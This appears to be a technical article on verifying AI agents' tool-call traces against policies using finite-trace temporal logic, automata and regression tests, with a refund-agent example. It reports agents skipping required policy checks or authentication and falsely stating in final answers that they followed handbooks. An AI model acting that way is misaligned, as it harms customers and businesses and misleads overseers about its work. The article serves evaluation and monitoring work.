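# Checking AI agents' tool calls with temporal logic and with trace similarity

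## Tool-call traces, policies and regression tests

An AI agent is a large language model that can call tools, which are functions in other software that look up an order, send an email or change a row in a database, for example. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and office tasks. Because an agent acts through its tool calls, the ordered record of those calls, known as its trace, is a natural place to check how it behaved. Two kinds of automatic check use traces. One tests a trace against rules in temporal logic, which can state that something must happen before or after something else, always, or never. The other measures how similar a run is to another run accepted as correct. Both can help developers see whether an agent still works properly after they change its model, instructions or code.

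### The agent loop and its record

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives the user's message, its standing instructions (the prompt) and a description of the tools. To use a tool, it writes out a proposed call with the tool's name and arguments, and the software around the model, called the environment, executes that call. The result goes into the text that the model reads at its next step. The model then either proposes another call or writes a reply and stops.

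A small refund agent will serve as the example throughout. A customer writes that order 118 arrived broken and asks for the money back. In the run that the agent's developers accept as correct, the model makes four calls:

| Position | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `get_order` | order 118 | delivered; customer paid 40 dollars |
| 1 | `check_policy` | order 118 | refund allowed |
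| 2 | `refund` | order 118, 40 dollars | paid |
| 3 | `email` | customer's address, refund notice | sent |

Each row is an event. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a framework for checking agent runs against logical rules, write the event at step i as

cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i)

where nᵢ is the name of the tool, aᵢ the arguments, rᵢ the result and i the position. The trace of a run with k calls is then the finite sequence τ = ⟨c₀, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁⟩. A reference trace is a recorded or hand-written run that counts as correct, and the four calls above make up the reference trace R. With the tool names alone, R is `get_order`, `check_policy`, `refund`, `email`.

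Real logs are messier than this table. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, record their agents with OpenTelemetry, a common framework for logging what software does. It stores every action, including tool calls, language model calls and reads from the agent's memory, as a "span" with an identifier, a name, start and end times and other attributes. In their set-up, one OpenTelemetry trace covers a single turn (one user message and the agent's response), so a five-turn conversation produces five separate traces that share a conversation identifier. Someone has to decide which spans count as events, join the turns in order and pick out the attributes that hold the arguments and the result. This step is the event mapping, and every later check depends on it.

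Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, uses "trace" more broadly, to mean the complete record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning and everything it wrote to the user. Limiting the trace to tool calls makes exact checks much easier, but it leaves out mistakes in what the agent writes, such as telling a customer in the chat that the money will arrive tomorrow when the company's terms allow ten days.

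### Policies

A policy is what an organisation requires of an agent's tool use, usually written in ordinary language. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks: the agent may cancel a flight with a refund only within 24 hours of the booking, or if the passenger bought travel insurance. Such policies can become long. In *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), a language model extracted checkable rules from the instructions of the τ²-bench airline agent, 68 about what the agent writes and 36 about the order and combination of its steps.

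The refund agent's policy has three requirements:

- The agent makes a refund only after a policy check.
- The agent never deletes a record.
- An email follows every refund at some later point.

In a well-built system, some tools enforce such rules themselves, but the tools in the benchmarks often don't. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) traces a class of failures in τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench to some tools that change stored data whenever a call's arguments are well-formed, even if the policy forbids the change. The refund agent's `refund` tool likewise pays out whatever amount it receives, whether or not `check_policy` ran first, so compliance depends entirely on the model.

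### What a test of the outcome misses

An agent's final answer is poor evidence of whether it followed the rules, though reading it is the easiest way to test the agent. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long workplace handbooks, agents ended nearly every failed run by confidently stating that they had followed the handbook, often citing the sections they had violated.

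A better test is to inspect the environment instead of the agent's reply. Anthropic calls the environment's final state the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. τ²-bench grades runs largely this way, by comparing the final database with the one a correct run would leave. This comparison catches many failures that an operator reading the conversation would miss. These silent failures, which leave the database wrong, made up 78% of all failures on the airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More*.

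But two runs can leave identical databases even when only one of them followed the policy. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a customer who wants to cancel a reservation, gives its number and says she made it this morning. In one run, the agent looks up the reservation, reads the booking date and cancels. In another, which the researchers call a near miss, it cancels without checking the date. If she is telling the truth, both runs end in the same state. Skipping the check causes harm when the customer is lying. In the researchers' other example, a patient at a clinic mentions being a Gold member, and almost every agent they tried calculated the payment without looking up the membership.

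The method counts near misses with guard code, small programs that a language model generates from the policy to test whether a call is allowed. For every call that changes data, it replays the guard, records which lookup the guard depends on, and searches earlier in the trace for that lookup or an equivalent one. If the search finds none, the agent acted without the information it needed. Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times. Among the runs that changed data and still ended in the correct state, 8% to 17% contained a near miss, depending on the model.

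*PolicyGuide* (2026) applied the same idea to individual calls and got higher numbers. When an agent had no added safeguards, 25.4% of the successful data-changing calls in passing airline runs and 47.6% in passing retail runs lacked a required earlier lookup. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because a run can contain several such calls and the guards also differ. Errors in machine-written code can affect both sets. When Rabinovich and colleagues had two models each write the search program, one program agreed perfectly with human labels, while the other repeatedly missed lookups that were in the trace.

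Some studies report much larger percentages, but they count more than skipped checks. Sharma and colleagues looked at 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect τ²-bench score and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them, or 83%. Across all of that model's runs, however, 449 of the 723 violations were cases where the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which rarely harms anyone. The judge was also a language model, although a hand check of 13 flagged violations found no false ones. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, report that 27% to 78% of the successes on τ-bench included a violation. Their count covers what the agent said as well as what it did. For two of the three models, more than half of the violations in the airline tasks were false statements about the policy or about retrieved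 data, most of which a tool-call trace would not show. The near-miss figures are probably a better guide to skipped checks alone, and they are still too high for a company that pays out money.

An agent can reach the right answer without following the required procedure. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models tasks with a prescribed order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the correct answer in 94.4% of its runs but satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls. Many of these violations appear to come from shortcuts, such as sending several calls at once when the procedure required them one after another. Conversely, Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance score of the seven but gave the right answer only 43.3% of the time. A serious test therefore checks both the trace and the outcome. The tools were artificial arithmetic functions, so the exact numbers may not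 carry over to a real refund desk.

Anthropic warns against checking for a specific sequence of tool calls. Its engineers found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee, and the engineers often prefer to grade what the agent produced. This seems right for exact sequences. An airline agent that must confirm that a flight is available can call the flight-status tool or search all flights on the route, and there is no reason to fail it for choosing the search. The warning applies much less to steps that the policy requires. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund task checks the final state of the ticket and the refund, but it also requires calls that verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100 dollars and send a confirmation.

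*PROBE* (2026) tests agents for policy violations through automated conversations. It treats a compliance failure as a matter of how the dialogue, the timing and arguments of the tool calls, and the policy's preconditions relate to one another. Neither the last message nor the final database state shows that relation.

### Changes to the agent, and regressions

A regression is a behaviour that was right before a change to the agent and is wrong after it. Software developers have long rerun old tests after every change to catch regressions. The same practice applies to agents, but far more things count as a change. Anthropic advises teams to run automated tests on each change to the agent and each upgrade of the model, with a separate set of regression tests that the agent should pass almost every time. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* extends this advice to the instruction and skill files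 that configure an agent, on the grounds that they steer its behaviour and deserve the same testing as code.

The clearest case is a change of model, which can introduce violations that the success rate doesn't reveal. Sharma and colleagues compared three models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on the same benchmark. The models' success rates were close, at 41.4%, 37.5% and 38.6% respectively, but their violations were very different. Only o4-mini skipped required authentication, changing accounts without verifying the customer's identity in seven instances across 140 runs. That count is small, so the rate is uncertain. Claude wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message 449 times, GPT-4.1 did so 29 times, and o4-mini never did. A team that replaced GPT-4.1 with o4-mini and watched only the success rate would have seen a small improvement and missed a new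 security problem.

Kohl and colleagues also note that language models are so sensitive to variations in the prompt that getting an agent to call a particular tool can take repeated attempts. A tool can be at fault even when the model and the prompt have stayed the same. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), which presents a system that turns recorded failures into regression tests, provides six small incidents in which a tool without a safety check let a harmful call through. In one, the agent took the refund amount from the order's identifier, and a cap inside the refund tool was enough to stop the refund.

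An unchanged agent can produce different traces from the same message. Chawla and Koul list three causes: a model's computation is not exactly reproducible even with deliberate randomness turned off, tools read data that has changed between runs, and retries alter the number of calls. A difference between two traces therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent has regressed.

### Six runs of a changed refund agent

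Suppose the developers change the refund agent and send it the request about order 118 again. A test run of the changed agent is a candidate trace. The table shows R and six candidates. Two tools in the table are new. `search_kb` searches the company's help articles, and `delete_record` removes the order from the database.

| Trace | Calls in order |
|---|---|
| R | `get_order`, `check_policy`, `refund`, `email` |
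| A | `get_order`, `refund`, `email` |
| B | `get_order`, `refund`, `check_policy`, `email` |
| C | `get_order`, `get_order`, `search_kb`, `check_policy`, `refund`, `email` |
| D | `get_order`, `check_policy`, `refund` (118 dollars), `email` |
| E | `get_order`, `check_policy` |
| F | `get_order`, `check_policy`, `refund`, `email`, `delete_record` |

Every `refund` call has the correct amount of 40 dollars, except in D, where the agent repeats the mistake from the Chronicle incident and enters the order number as the amount. The lookups return the same results as in R, so in E the agent stops after `check_policy` has reported that the refund is allowed.

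## Ordering and prohibition rules in temporal logic

The reference run R and the test run B contain the same four tool calls, but in B the agent paid the customer before it checked the policy. To catch such a mistake automatically, a developer has to state the required order in a form that a program can evaluate. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for this. It adds operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not".

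### From endless programs to finite runs

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs. Most earlier work on correctness dealt with programs that compute a result and stop. That approach does not suit an operating system, which is supposed to keep running. Pnueli therefore focused on two kinds of properties of the whole run. An invariance holds at every moment, for example that two programs never use a protected resource at the same time. An eventuality connects two moments, for example that the system grants every request at some point after it arrives. Two operators, G ("henceforth always") and F ("it will be"), are enough to express these properties. The formula G(p → F q) means that whenever p is true, q is true then or later.

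The refund agent's ban on deleting records is an invariance, and its duty to send an email after a refund is an eventuality. The rule that a policy check must come before any refund is an ordering requirement. Pnueli mentioned an ordering requirement, that an operating system serve the user who asked first, but set it aside in favour of the two simpler kinds. Present-day LTL expresses such requirements with an additional operator, until. It also has an operator for the next moment, which Pnueli added in another paper because the logic without it was too weak to prove invariances.

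Pnueli was mainly concerned with runs that go on forever, whereas an agent's trace ends. Researchers in planning and business process management had been applying LTL to finite sequences with little discussion of how this changes the formulas' meaning. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi examined the differences in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. They call the finite-trace version LTLf, and it has the same syntax as LTL.

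Researchers who study AI agents have since adopted LTLf. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, interprets safety properties of an agent's plan in LTLf because a plan is a finite sequence. It gives authentication before data access as an example of an ordering constraint. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) states rules for tool-call traces directly in LTLf, including one that allows a refund only after a policy check.

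### Syntax and truth conditions

The smallest formulas are propositions, which are true or false at each position of a trace. For the refund agent, one proposition per tool is enough to begin with. The proposition `refund` is true at position i exactly when the event at i is a call to the refund tool. Propositions can also describe things other than tool calls. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a system that checks web agents against LTL rules, uses some propositions for the agent's actions and others for the state of its environment. The event mapping has to determine the truth value of each proposition before any formula can be evaluated.

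Larger formulas follow this grammar, where p is any proposition:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | X φ | φ₁ U φ₂

The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", and "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are defined from them in the usual way. X means "next" and U means "until". F φ, "eventually", abbreviates true U φ, and G φ, "always", abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. In a trace of k events, the last position is k − 1, written "last" in the table.

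| Formula | True at position i when |
|---|---|
| p | p is true at i |
| ¬φ | φ is not true at i |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ and φ₂ are both true at i |
| X φ | i < last, and φ is true at i + 1 |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ last, and φ₁ is true at every position from i up to but not including j |
| F φ | φ is true at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ last |
| G φ | φ is true at every position j with i ≤ j ≤ last |

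A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. "Eventually" and "always" both include the present position, which matters in several of the rules below. The informal explanation of "until" in De Giacomo and Vardi's paper swaps its two arguments, so readers should rely on the formal definition there.

Notation also varies. De Giacomo and Vardi write a circle, a diamond and a box for X, F and G. *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (Favorito, 2020) proposes a standard syntax for finite-trace logics, because the lack of one makes it hard to move formulas between tools.

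### The refund policy as three formulas

The three requirements of the refund policy become three rules:

- Precedence: `(¬refund U check_policy) ∨ G ¬refund`
- Absence: `G ¬delete_record`
- Response: `G(refund → F email)`

The precedence rule has two halves because "until" requires its second argument to become true, so `¬refund U check_policy` holds only if a policy check happens. On its own, this half would fail a run in which the agent only told a customer where a parcel was, with no refund and no need for a check. The second half, `G ¬refund`, lets such runs pass. Logicians often shorten the combination to `¬refund W check_policy`, where W is "weak until".

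On R, evaluation starts at position 0, and the first policy check is at position 1. The only earlier event is `get_order`, which is not a refund, so the until formula is true and the rule holds. In B, the only policy check is at position 2. The until formula is false because it requires that no refund come before that check, and there is one at position 1. The other half of the rule requires that the trace contain no refunds at all, so it is false too, and B violates the rule.

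A program can do the same work by filling in a table, one row per part of the formula, from the last position back to the first:

| Part of the formula | R: positions 0, 1, 2, 3 | B: positions 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `¬refund` | true, true, false, true | true, false, true, true |
| `check_policy` | false, true, false, false | false, false, true, false |
| `¬refund U check_policy` | true, true, false, false | false, false, true, false |
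| `G ¬refund` | false, false, false, true | false, false, true, true |
| Whole rule | **true**, true, false, true | **false**, false, true, true |

Whether a trace satisfies the rule depends only on the rule's value at position 0. The rule is false at position 2 of R, where the refund happens and no check follows, but R still satisfies the rule because the check came earlier.

Run A, which skips the check, also violates the precedence rule, and run F violates the absence rule by deleting the order. Run D passes all three rules although it pays 118 dollars instead of 40, because these propositions do not include amounts.

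Every call in B would be acceptable in some other run, so a guard that examines calls one at a time has a hard time enforcing order. Xiao and colleagues built a violating trace for each of four rules. The violations were a refund before the policy check, a change to a file after a money-laundering check, a third transfer where the limit is two, and an unconfirmed message sent after the agent had read untrusted content. Each call also occurred in a compliant trace, so a guard without memory inevitably missed all four violations. The LTLf checker caught them and passed the compliant traces. These four hand-built traces show why such a checker needs the call history, but they can't show how well it does on real logs.

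The precedence rule also has a past-time form, `H(refund → O check_policy)`, evaluated at the last event. It means that at every position so far (H), if there is a refund, there has been a policy check at that position or before (O, for "once"). Many people will find this closer to the policy's wording. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, 2020) reports that the past-time version has the same expressive power as LTLf, but that translating between them takes a lot of computation. A team therefore does best to write each rule in the form it intends to use.

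### A small stock of patterns

Few people need to write formulas from scratch. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett catalogued recurring kinds of requirement so that engineers without training in logic could reuse them. According to George Mason University's lecture slides *Specification Checking*, they examined more than 500 specifications to compile the catalogue. The slides contrast it with an older classification by Manna and Pnueli, which sorts formulas by their shape. A catalogue organised by meaning is more helpful to an engineer who knows what the agent must do but not yet how to write it as a formula.

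Declare, a language from process mining (the analysis of event logs from business processes), takes a similar approach. Maja Pesic, Wil van der Aalst and colleagues designed it so that analysts can describe a process through constraints such as "response" and "precedence" instead of drawing every permitted route. Anything the constraints don't forbid is allowed, which suits agents because they often find acceptable routes that nobody planned.

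The table gives the patterns most useful for tool calls. The letters a and b stand for any two tools.

| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | `G ¬a` | The agent never calls `delete_record`. |
| Existence | `F a` | The agent looks up the order at some point. |
| Precedence | `(¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b` | The agent makes a refund only after a policy check. |
| Response | `G(a → F b)` | An email follows every refund at some later point. |
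| Immediate succession | `G(a → X b)` | The very next call after a refund is an email. |
| At most k calls (here k = 2) | `¬F(a ∧ X F(a ∧ X F a))` | The agent searches the help articles no more than twice. |
| After a, never b | `G(a → G ¬b)` | Once the agent has emailed the customer, it makes no refund. |

Response rules, which require something to happen after a call, are a good reason to use temporal logic. Xiao and colleagues compare their system with FORGE, which enforces agent policies without temporal operators. FORGE can require that something happened before a call, but it can't enforce response rules.

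Immediate succession forbids any other call between the two it names. If the agent searches the help articles between the refund and the email, perhaps to find the right wording, it violates the rule although the customer is no worse off. Xiao and colleagues use the pattern for live enforcement, where their system can ask the agent to make the required call next and reject anything else. For testing recorded runs, the response pattern usually works better.

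The formula in the table allows at most two calls by forbidding three, each later than the one before. For a different limit k, the formula needs k + 1 nested copies of a. "At most one refund" is therefore `G(refund → ¬X F refund)`. Following the "after a, never b" pattern instead gives `G(refund → G ¬refund)`, which forbids refunds entirely because the inner G includes the present position, so a single refund contradicts it.

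Copying a formula from the catalogue can also produce a rule that miscounts tool calls. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the web page that lists the formulas for Dwyer and colleagues' patterns, includes one for "at most two", which in the notation used here is `¬P W (P W (¬P W (P W G ¬P)))`. It limits how often P *becomes* true, so three refunds in a row count as one stretch of P and don't violate the rule. This way of counting suits a condition that lasts, such as "the door is open", but tool calls are momentary events and each one should count. Chechik and Păun (1999), in *Events in Property Patterns*, extended the pattern system to events, which they define as changes in the values of variables.

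Dwyer and colleagues' patterns also come with a scope, the part of the run in which the requirement applies. It can be the whole run, the part before some event R, the part after some event Q, the stretch between Q and R, or the stretch after Q until R. The last two sound interchangeable. Suppose that a fraud check can flag an order, and the agent must then make no refund until a supervisor approves it:

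- Between: `G((flag ∧ ¬approve ∧ F approve) → (¬refund U approve))`
- After–until: `G((flag ∧ ¬approve) → (¬refund W approve))`

If the order is flagged and the agent pays without the supervisor ever approving, the "between" formula still holds, because it applies only to stretches that end in an approval. The payment does violate the "after–until" formula.

Scope also matters for the fourth rule in Xiao and colleagues' small test. As worded, the rule requires an agent that has read untrusted content to get a new confirmation before sending a message. Their formula, `(¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send`, is the plain precedence pattern and doesn't mention the reading. An agent can therefore satisfy it by getting a confirmation, reading a malicious web page and then sending a message. The formula `G(read → (¬send W confirm))` would match the wording better, because each reading triggers the requirement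 again.

### What changes when the trace ends

A finite trace, unlike an infinite one, has a last position with no next position. In LTLf, X φ is false at that last position for every φ, even when φ is "true". De Giacomo and Vardi use this to define the last position by the formula Last = ¬X true.

Under this convention, `¬X delete_record` ("it is not the case that the next call is a deletion") and `X ¬delete_record` ("the next call is not a deletion") differ at the last event of a finite trace, although they are equivalent in ordinary LTL. Suppose a developer wants to forbid a deletion directly after a refund and writes `G(refund → X ¬delete_record)`. A run that ends with the refund violates this rule even though nothing was deleted, because `X` requires a next call to exist. `G(refund → ¬X delete_record)` avoids this false alarm and behaves as intended.

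To avoid such mistakes, many people use two versions of next. Strong next is X, as defined above. Weak next, WX, is true if the next event satisfies φ or if there is no next event (WX φ = ¬X ¬φ). Prohibitions need weak next, but strong next is right for rules that require something to happen, such as "an email comes directly after every refund", because a run that stops at the refund has left out the email.

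Weak next also helps with a gap in the precedence rule, which restricts only the refunds that come before the first policy check. Suppose a customer reports two broken orders. The agent checks the policy once and then makes two refunds. The rule holds, even though nobody checked whether the second refund was allowed. To require a new check for each refund, a developer can write:

`(¬refund W check_policy) ∧ G(refund → WX (¬refund W check_policy))`

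After each refund, the requirement restarts at the next event. If the refund is the last event, weak next is true and the run passes. Declare includes this constraint as "alternate precedence". The formula still does not ensure that the check and the refund concern the same order, because it does not compare the calls' arguments.

People who know LTL from its original use on infinite traces may also misread G F p and F G p on finite ones. On an infinite trace, G F p means that p happens infinitely often, and F G p means that p is true forever from some point on. In Manna and Pnueli's classification, as George Mason University reproduces it, both are basic forms, named "response" and "persistence". (This "response" is different from the pattern of the same name.) On a finite trace, both formulas mean that p is true at the last event.

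If G F p holds, then F p holds at the last event. No event follows it, so p must be true there. Conversely, if p is true at the last event, then F p holds at every event, so G F p holds. If F G p holds, then p is true throughout some final stretch of the trace. Every such stretch includes the last event, so p must be true there.

In LTLf, `G F email` requires the agent's last tool call to be an email, though a developer might write it to mean that the agent should keep the customer informed. An agent that sends three emails and then looks up a help article fails, while one that leaves the customer without news until a single email at the end passes. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting "always" and "eventually" directly is never useful in LTLf. The combination keeps its meaning when there is a condition between them, as in `G(refund → F email)`.

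### Rules that hold because nothing happened

In run E, the policy check allows a refund, but the agent never makes it. The run still satisfies all three rules. The two rules that require a check and an email for every refund hold because there is no refund, and the rule against deleting records holds because the agent deletes none.

Logicians call it vacuous satisfaction when a rule holds only because the situation it governs never arose. The response rule has the form "if there is a refund, then …", which is true wherever there is no refund. This is dangerous in regression testing, because if a change stopped the agent from issuing any refunds, a test suite made up of such rules would still pass.

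Adding an existence rule solves this problem. For the test with order 118, `F refund` requires a refund at some point. E violates it, while R and the other five runs satisfy it. But this rule can't be part of the general policy, because a correct agent makes no refund when a customer asks for one after the deadline, and `F refund` would raise a false alarm. Existence rules therefore apply only to test cases where the right action is known, while the three policy rules apply to every run.

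A developer could try to avoid this by making the requirement conditional on the result of the check, as in `G(refund_allowed → F refund)`, where `refund_allowed` is true at a policy check with a positive result. This rule works for all customers, and E violates it. However, an agent that never checks the policy never receives a positive result, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. The test therefore also needs an unconditional requirement, such as `F check_policy` for a customer who asks for a refund. It also helps if the checker reports how often each rule's condition occurred, since a rule that used to apply in most runs and suddenly applies in none is a sign that the agent's behaviour has changed.

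An agent that replies without calling any tool produces an empty trace. De Giacomo and Vardi's definition evaluates a formula at position 0, which an empty trace doesn't have, so the formula's truth value is undefined. The simplest fix is for the event mapping to add an artificial `start` event at the beginning of every trace. The prohibitions then hold, and existence rules such as `F refund` fail, as they should.

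### Parallel calls

Everything so far assumes that the calls have a single order. Many agents can send several calls in one step, and the software may run them at the same time. Suppose the agent looks up the order, then requests `check_policy` and `refund` together, and finally sends the email. The agent can't have used the result of the policy check, because it requested the refund before that result existed. This defeats the policy's purpose, just as in run B. Elkoussy and Perez's experiments suggest that this shortcut is common.

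LTLf can represent such a step directly. In De Giacomo and Vardi's definition, each position holds a set of true propositions, so `check_policy` and `refund` can both be true at position 1. But then the precedence rule passes. The until formula needs a policy check at some position j and no refund *before* j. With j = 1, only the order lookup comes before, so the condition is met. To require the check to come strictly first, the rule must exclude a refund in the same step:

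`(¬refund U (check_policy ∧ ¬refund)) ∨ G ¬refund`

In the response rule, an email sent in the same step as the refund satisfies `F email`, so an agent could tell the customer the money is on its way before learning whether the payment succeeded. `G(refund → X F email)` requires the email to come in a later step.

Grouping parallel calls into a set creates a worse problem for rules that count calls. A proposition is either true or false at a position, so it can't show how many times a call was made there. If the agent sends two refunds in one step, `refund` is true at one position, and the rule "at most one refund" holds even though the company paid twice. A mapping that groups parallel calls needs a separate proposition for "more than one refund in this step".

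The alternative is to give each call its own position, in the order the log lists them. A double refund then counts as two refunds. But when the policy check and the refund share a step, the verdict depends on which one the log happens to list first, even though the agent did the same thing either way. The precedence rule passes if the policy check is first and fails if the refund is.

Xiao and colleagues give each agent action one position. Their system adds a tool's result to the record of the call rather than giving it a separate position. "Next" therefore means the agent's next action, which keeps rules short. For parallel calls, though, the positions alone don't show whether a result had arrived before the agent made its next request. A developer who needs this information can split each call into two events, one for the request and one for the result, and write `¬refund_request W check_policy_result`.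 The OpenTelemetry spans that Kohl and colleagues record contain the start and end times needed for this.

A team can also forbid parallel calls. In an encoding of planning problems, De Giacomo and Vardi give a formula that requires exactly one action at every position. At least one action must be true, and any action that is true excludes all the others. This rule is probably too strict for agents, because parallel lookups are harmless and save time. It makes more sense to restrict only calls that change data.

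### What LTLf can and cannot express

De Giacomo and Vardi describe exactly what LTLf can express by comparing it with regular expressions, which programmers use to search text. A regular expression describes a set of sequences using choice ("this or that"), concatenation ("this, then that") and the star (any number of repetitions). The sets that regular expressions can describe are called regular languages, and they are exactly the sets that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can recognise.

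Star-free expressions use complement, meaning "every sequence except these", instead of the star. They can still express some patterns that are usually written with a star. "Anything at all" is the complement of the empty set, and the absence rule is the complement of "anything, then `delete_record`, then anything". LTLf can express exactly the star-free regular languages, which are the sets of sequences that star-free expressions describe.

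Whether a trace contains an even number of calls is a regular property but not a star-free one. An automaton can check it with two states, "even" and "odd", by switching between them at each call. LTLf cannot express this property. For any given formula, once a run of identical calls is long enough, adding another no longer affects the verdict, even though each added call changes whether the total is even.

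An LTLf formula over a tool's name can't check whether the agent called the tool an even number of times. Most tool-use policies don't need this check, but it could matter for a tool that toggles something, such as `toggle_maintenance_mode` on a website. If maintenance mode is off at the start and must be off at the end, the agent has to call the tool an even number of times. With separate tools for on and off, `G(on → F off)` comes close, and the slightly longer `G(on → X (¬on U off))` also prevents the agent from switching the mode on twice without switching it off in between. A proposition for the current mode, set from the tool's result, would also work.

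De Giacomo and Vardi address this limitation with a richer logic, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which allows regular expressions inside its formulas and covers all the regular languages. LDLf is no harder to reason with than LTLf in the worst case. Deciding whether any trace could satisfy a formula is PSPACE-complete for both, which in practice means that the time needed can grow exponentially with the formula's length. Evaluating one finished trace is much easier, as the table for R and B suggests. A team faces the harder problem when it checks whether its rules contradict one another, as `F refund` and `G ¬refund` do. Xiao and colleagues test their whole set of rules for contradictions and report the smallest groups that conflict.

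Some requirements cannot be expressed in either logic. "At no point has the agent made more refunds than a supervisor has approved" requires a count that can grow without limit, and a finite automaton has only a fixed number of states. A monitor can keep such counts itself and pass the logic a true-or-false proposition, as Xiao and colleagues do for their limit of two transfers. De Giacomo and Vardi also point out that formulas of this kind describe only what happens in a run, so they can require that a refund have a valid approval, but not that an agent with a valid approval be able to make the refund.

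## Checking finished and unfinished runs

Once a run has ended, a program can evaluate a formula from the last event back to the first, as in the table for R and B. During a run the last event hasn't happened yet, so stopping a bad refund before the money leaves the account requires a checker that reads events as they arrive. An automaton compiled from the formula can check both finished and unfinished runs.

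### Working backwards from the last event

Backward evaluation is fast because a temporal formula's value at position i depends only on the values of its parts at i and on values the program has already computed for i + 1:

| Formula | Value at position i | Value at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ at i + 1 | false |
| F φ | φ at i, or F φ at i + 1 | φ |
| G φ | φ at i, and G φ at i + 1 | φ |
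| φ₁ U φ₂ | φ₂ at i, or both φ₁ at i and φ₁ U φ₂ at i + 1 | φ₂ |

Suppose a run stops right after the refund: `get_order`, `check_policy`, `refund`. To evaluate the response rule `G(refund → F email)`, the program starts at position 2 and works backward. Position 2 has no email, so `F email` is false. Since `refund` is true, `refund → F email` is false, and so is the whole formula. Positions 1 and 0 have no refund, but `G` also requires the condition to hold at every later position, so the formula stays false and the run violates the rule.

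With k events and a formula of m parts, the program takes about k × m steps. It needs only the values for the current position and the next one, so its memory use depends on the formula's size but not on the trace's length. *Synthesizing Dynamic Programming Algorithms from Linear Temporal Logic Formulae* (Rosu and Havelund, 2001) gives an algorithm that generates such a program from a formula. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (2012) proves that many processors can share the work efficiently, although few agent traces are long enough to need it.

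Past-time formulas, which refer to earlier calls, can also be checked with little stored information. For `H(refund → O check_policy)`, a program stores only whether a policy check has occurred and whether the rule has held so far. In B, no policy check has occurred when the refund arrives, so the second value becomes false and stays false. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Rosu, 2002) shows how to generate checkers for past-time formulas, and these checkers also need only linear time and constant memory. A team that writes its rules in this form can check them during a run without building an automaton.

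### From a rule to an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a fixed set of states and begins in one of them. Each event moves it to exactly one next state. Some states are accepting, and a finished trace satisfies the rule if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

The precedence rule, "a refund only after a policy check", needs three states:

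| State | After `check_policy` | After `refund` | After any other call | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (start) | checked | violated | waiting | yes |
| checked | checked | checked | checked | yes |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | no |

"Waiting" is an accepting state because a run without any refund needs no policy check. The response rule, "an email follows every refund", needs only two states:

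| State | After `refund` | After `email` | After any other call | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| settled (start) | owed | settled | settled | yes |
| owed | owed | settled | owed | no |

The next table gives the state of each automaton after each event of R and B.

| Rule and run | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence, R | waiting | checked | checked | checked | satisfied |
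| Precedence, B | waiting | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| Response, R | settled | settled | owed | settled | satisfied |
| Response, B | settled | owed | owed | settled | satisfied |

The automata make some consequences of a formula easier to spot. In the "owed" state, a further refund changes nothing, so a single email at the end satisfies the response rule for any number of refunds. The rule is too weak if each customer should receive a separate message. In the precedence table, a run never leaves the "checked" state once it enters, so one policy check covers every later refund.

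An automaton also has a verdict before the first event, depending on whether its start state is accepting. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines the truth of formulas on the empty trace, which the 2013 definition left open. Prohibitions hold on the empty trace and existence rules fail, as they do after an artificial `start` event.

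### How large the automaton can get

De Giacomo and colleagues first translate a formula into a nondeterministic automaton, in which one event can lead to several possible next states. A trace passes if at least one path ends in an accepting state. The number of states is at most exponential in the formula's length. Converting this automaton to a deterministic one (a DFA) can, in the worst case, make the number of states doubly exponential, because each new state stands for a set of old states, and n states have 2ⁿ subsets.

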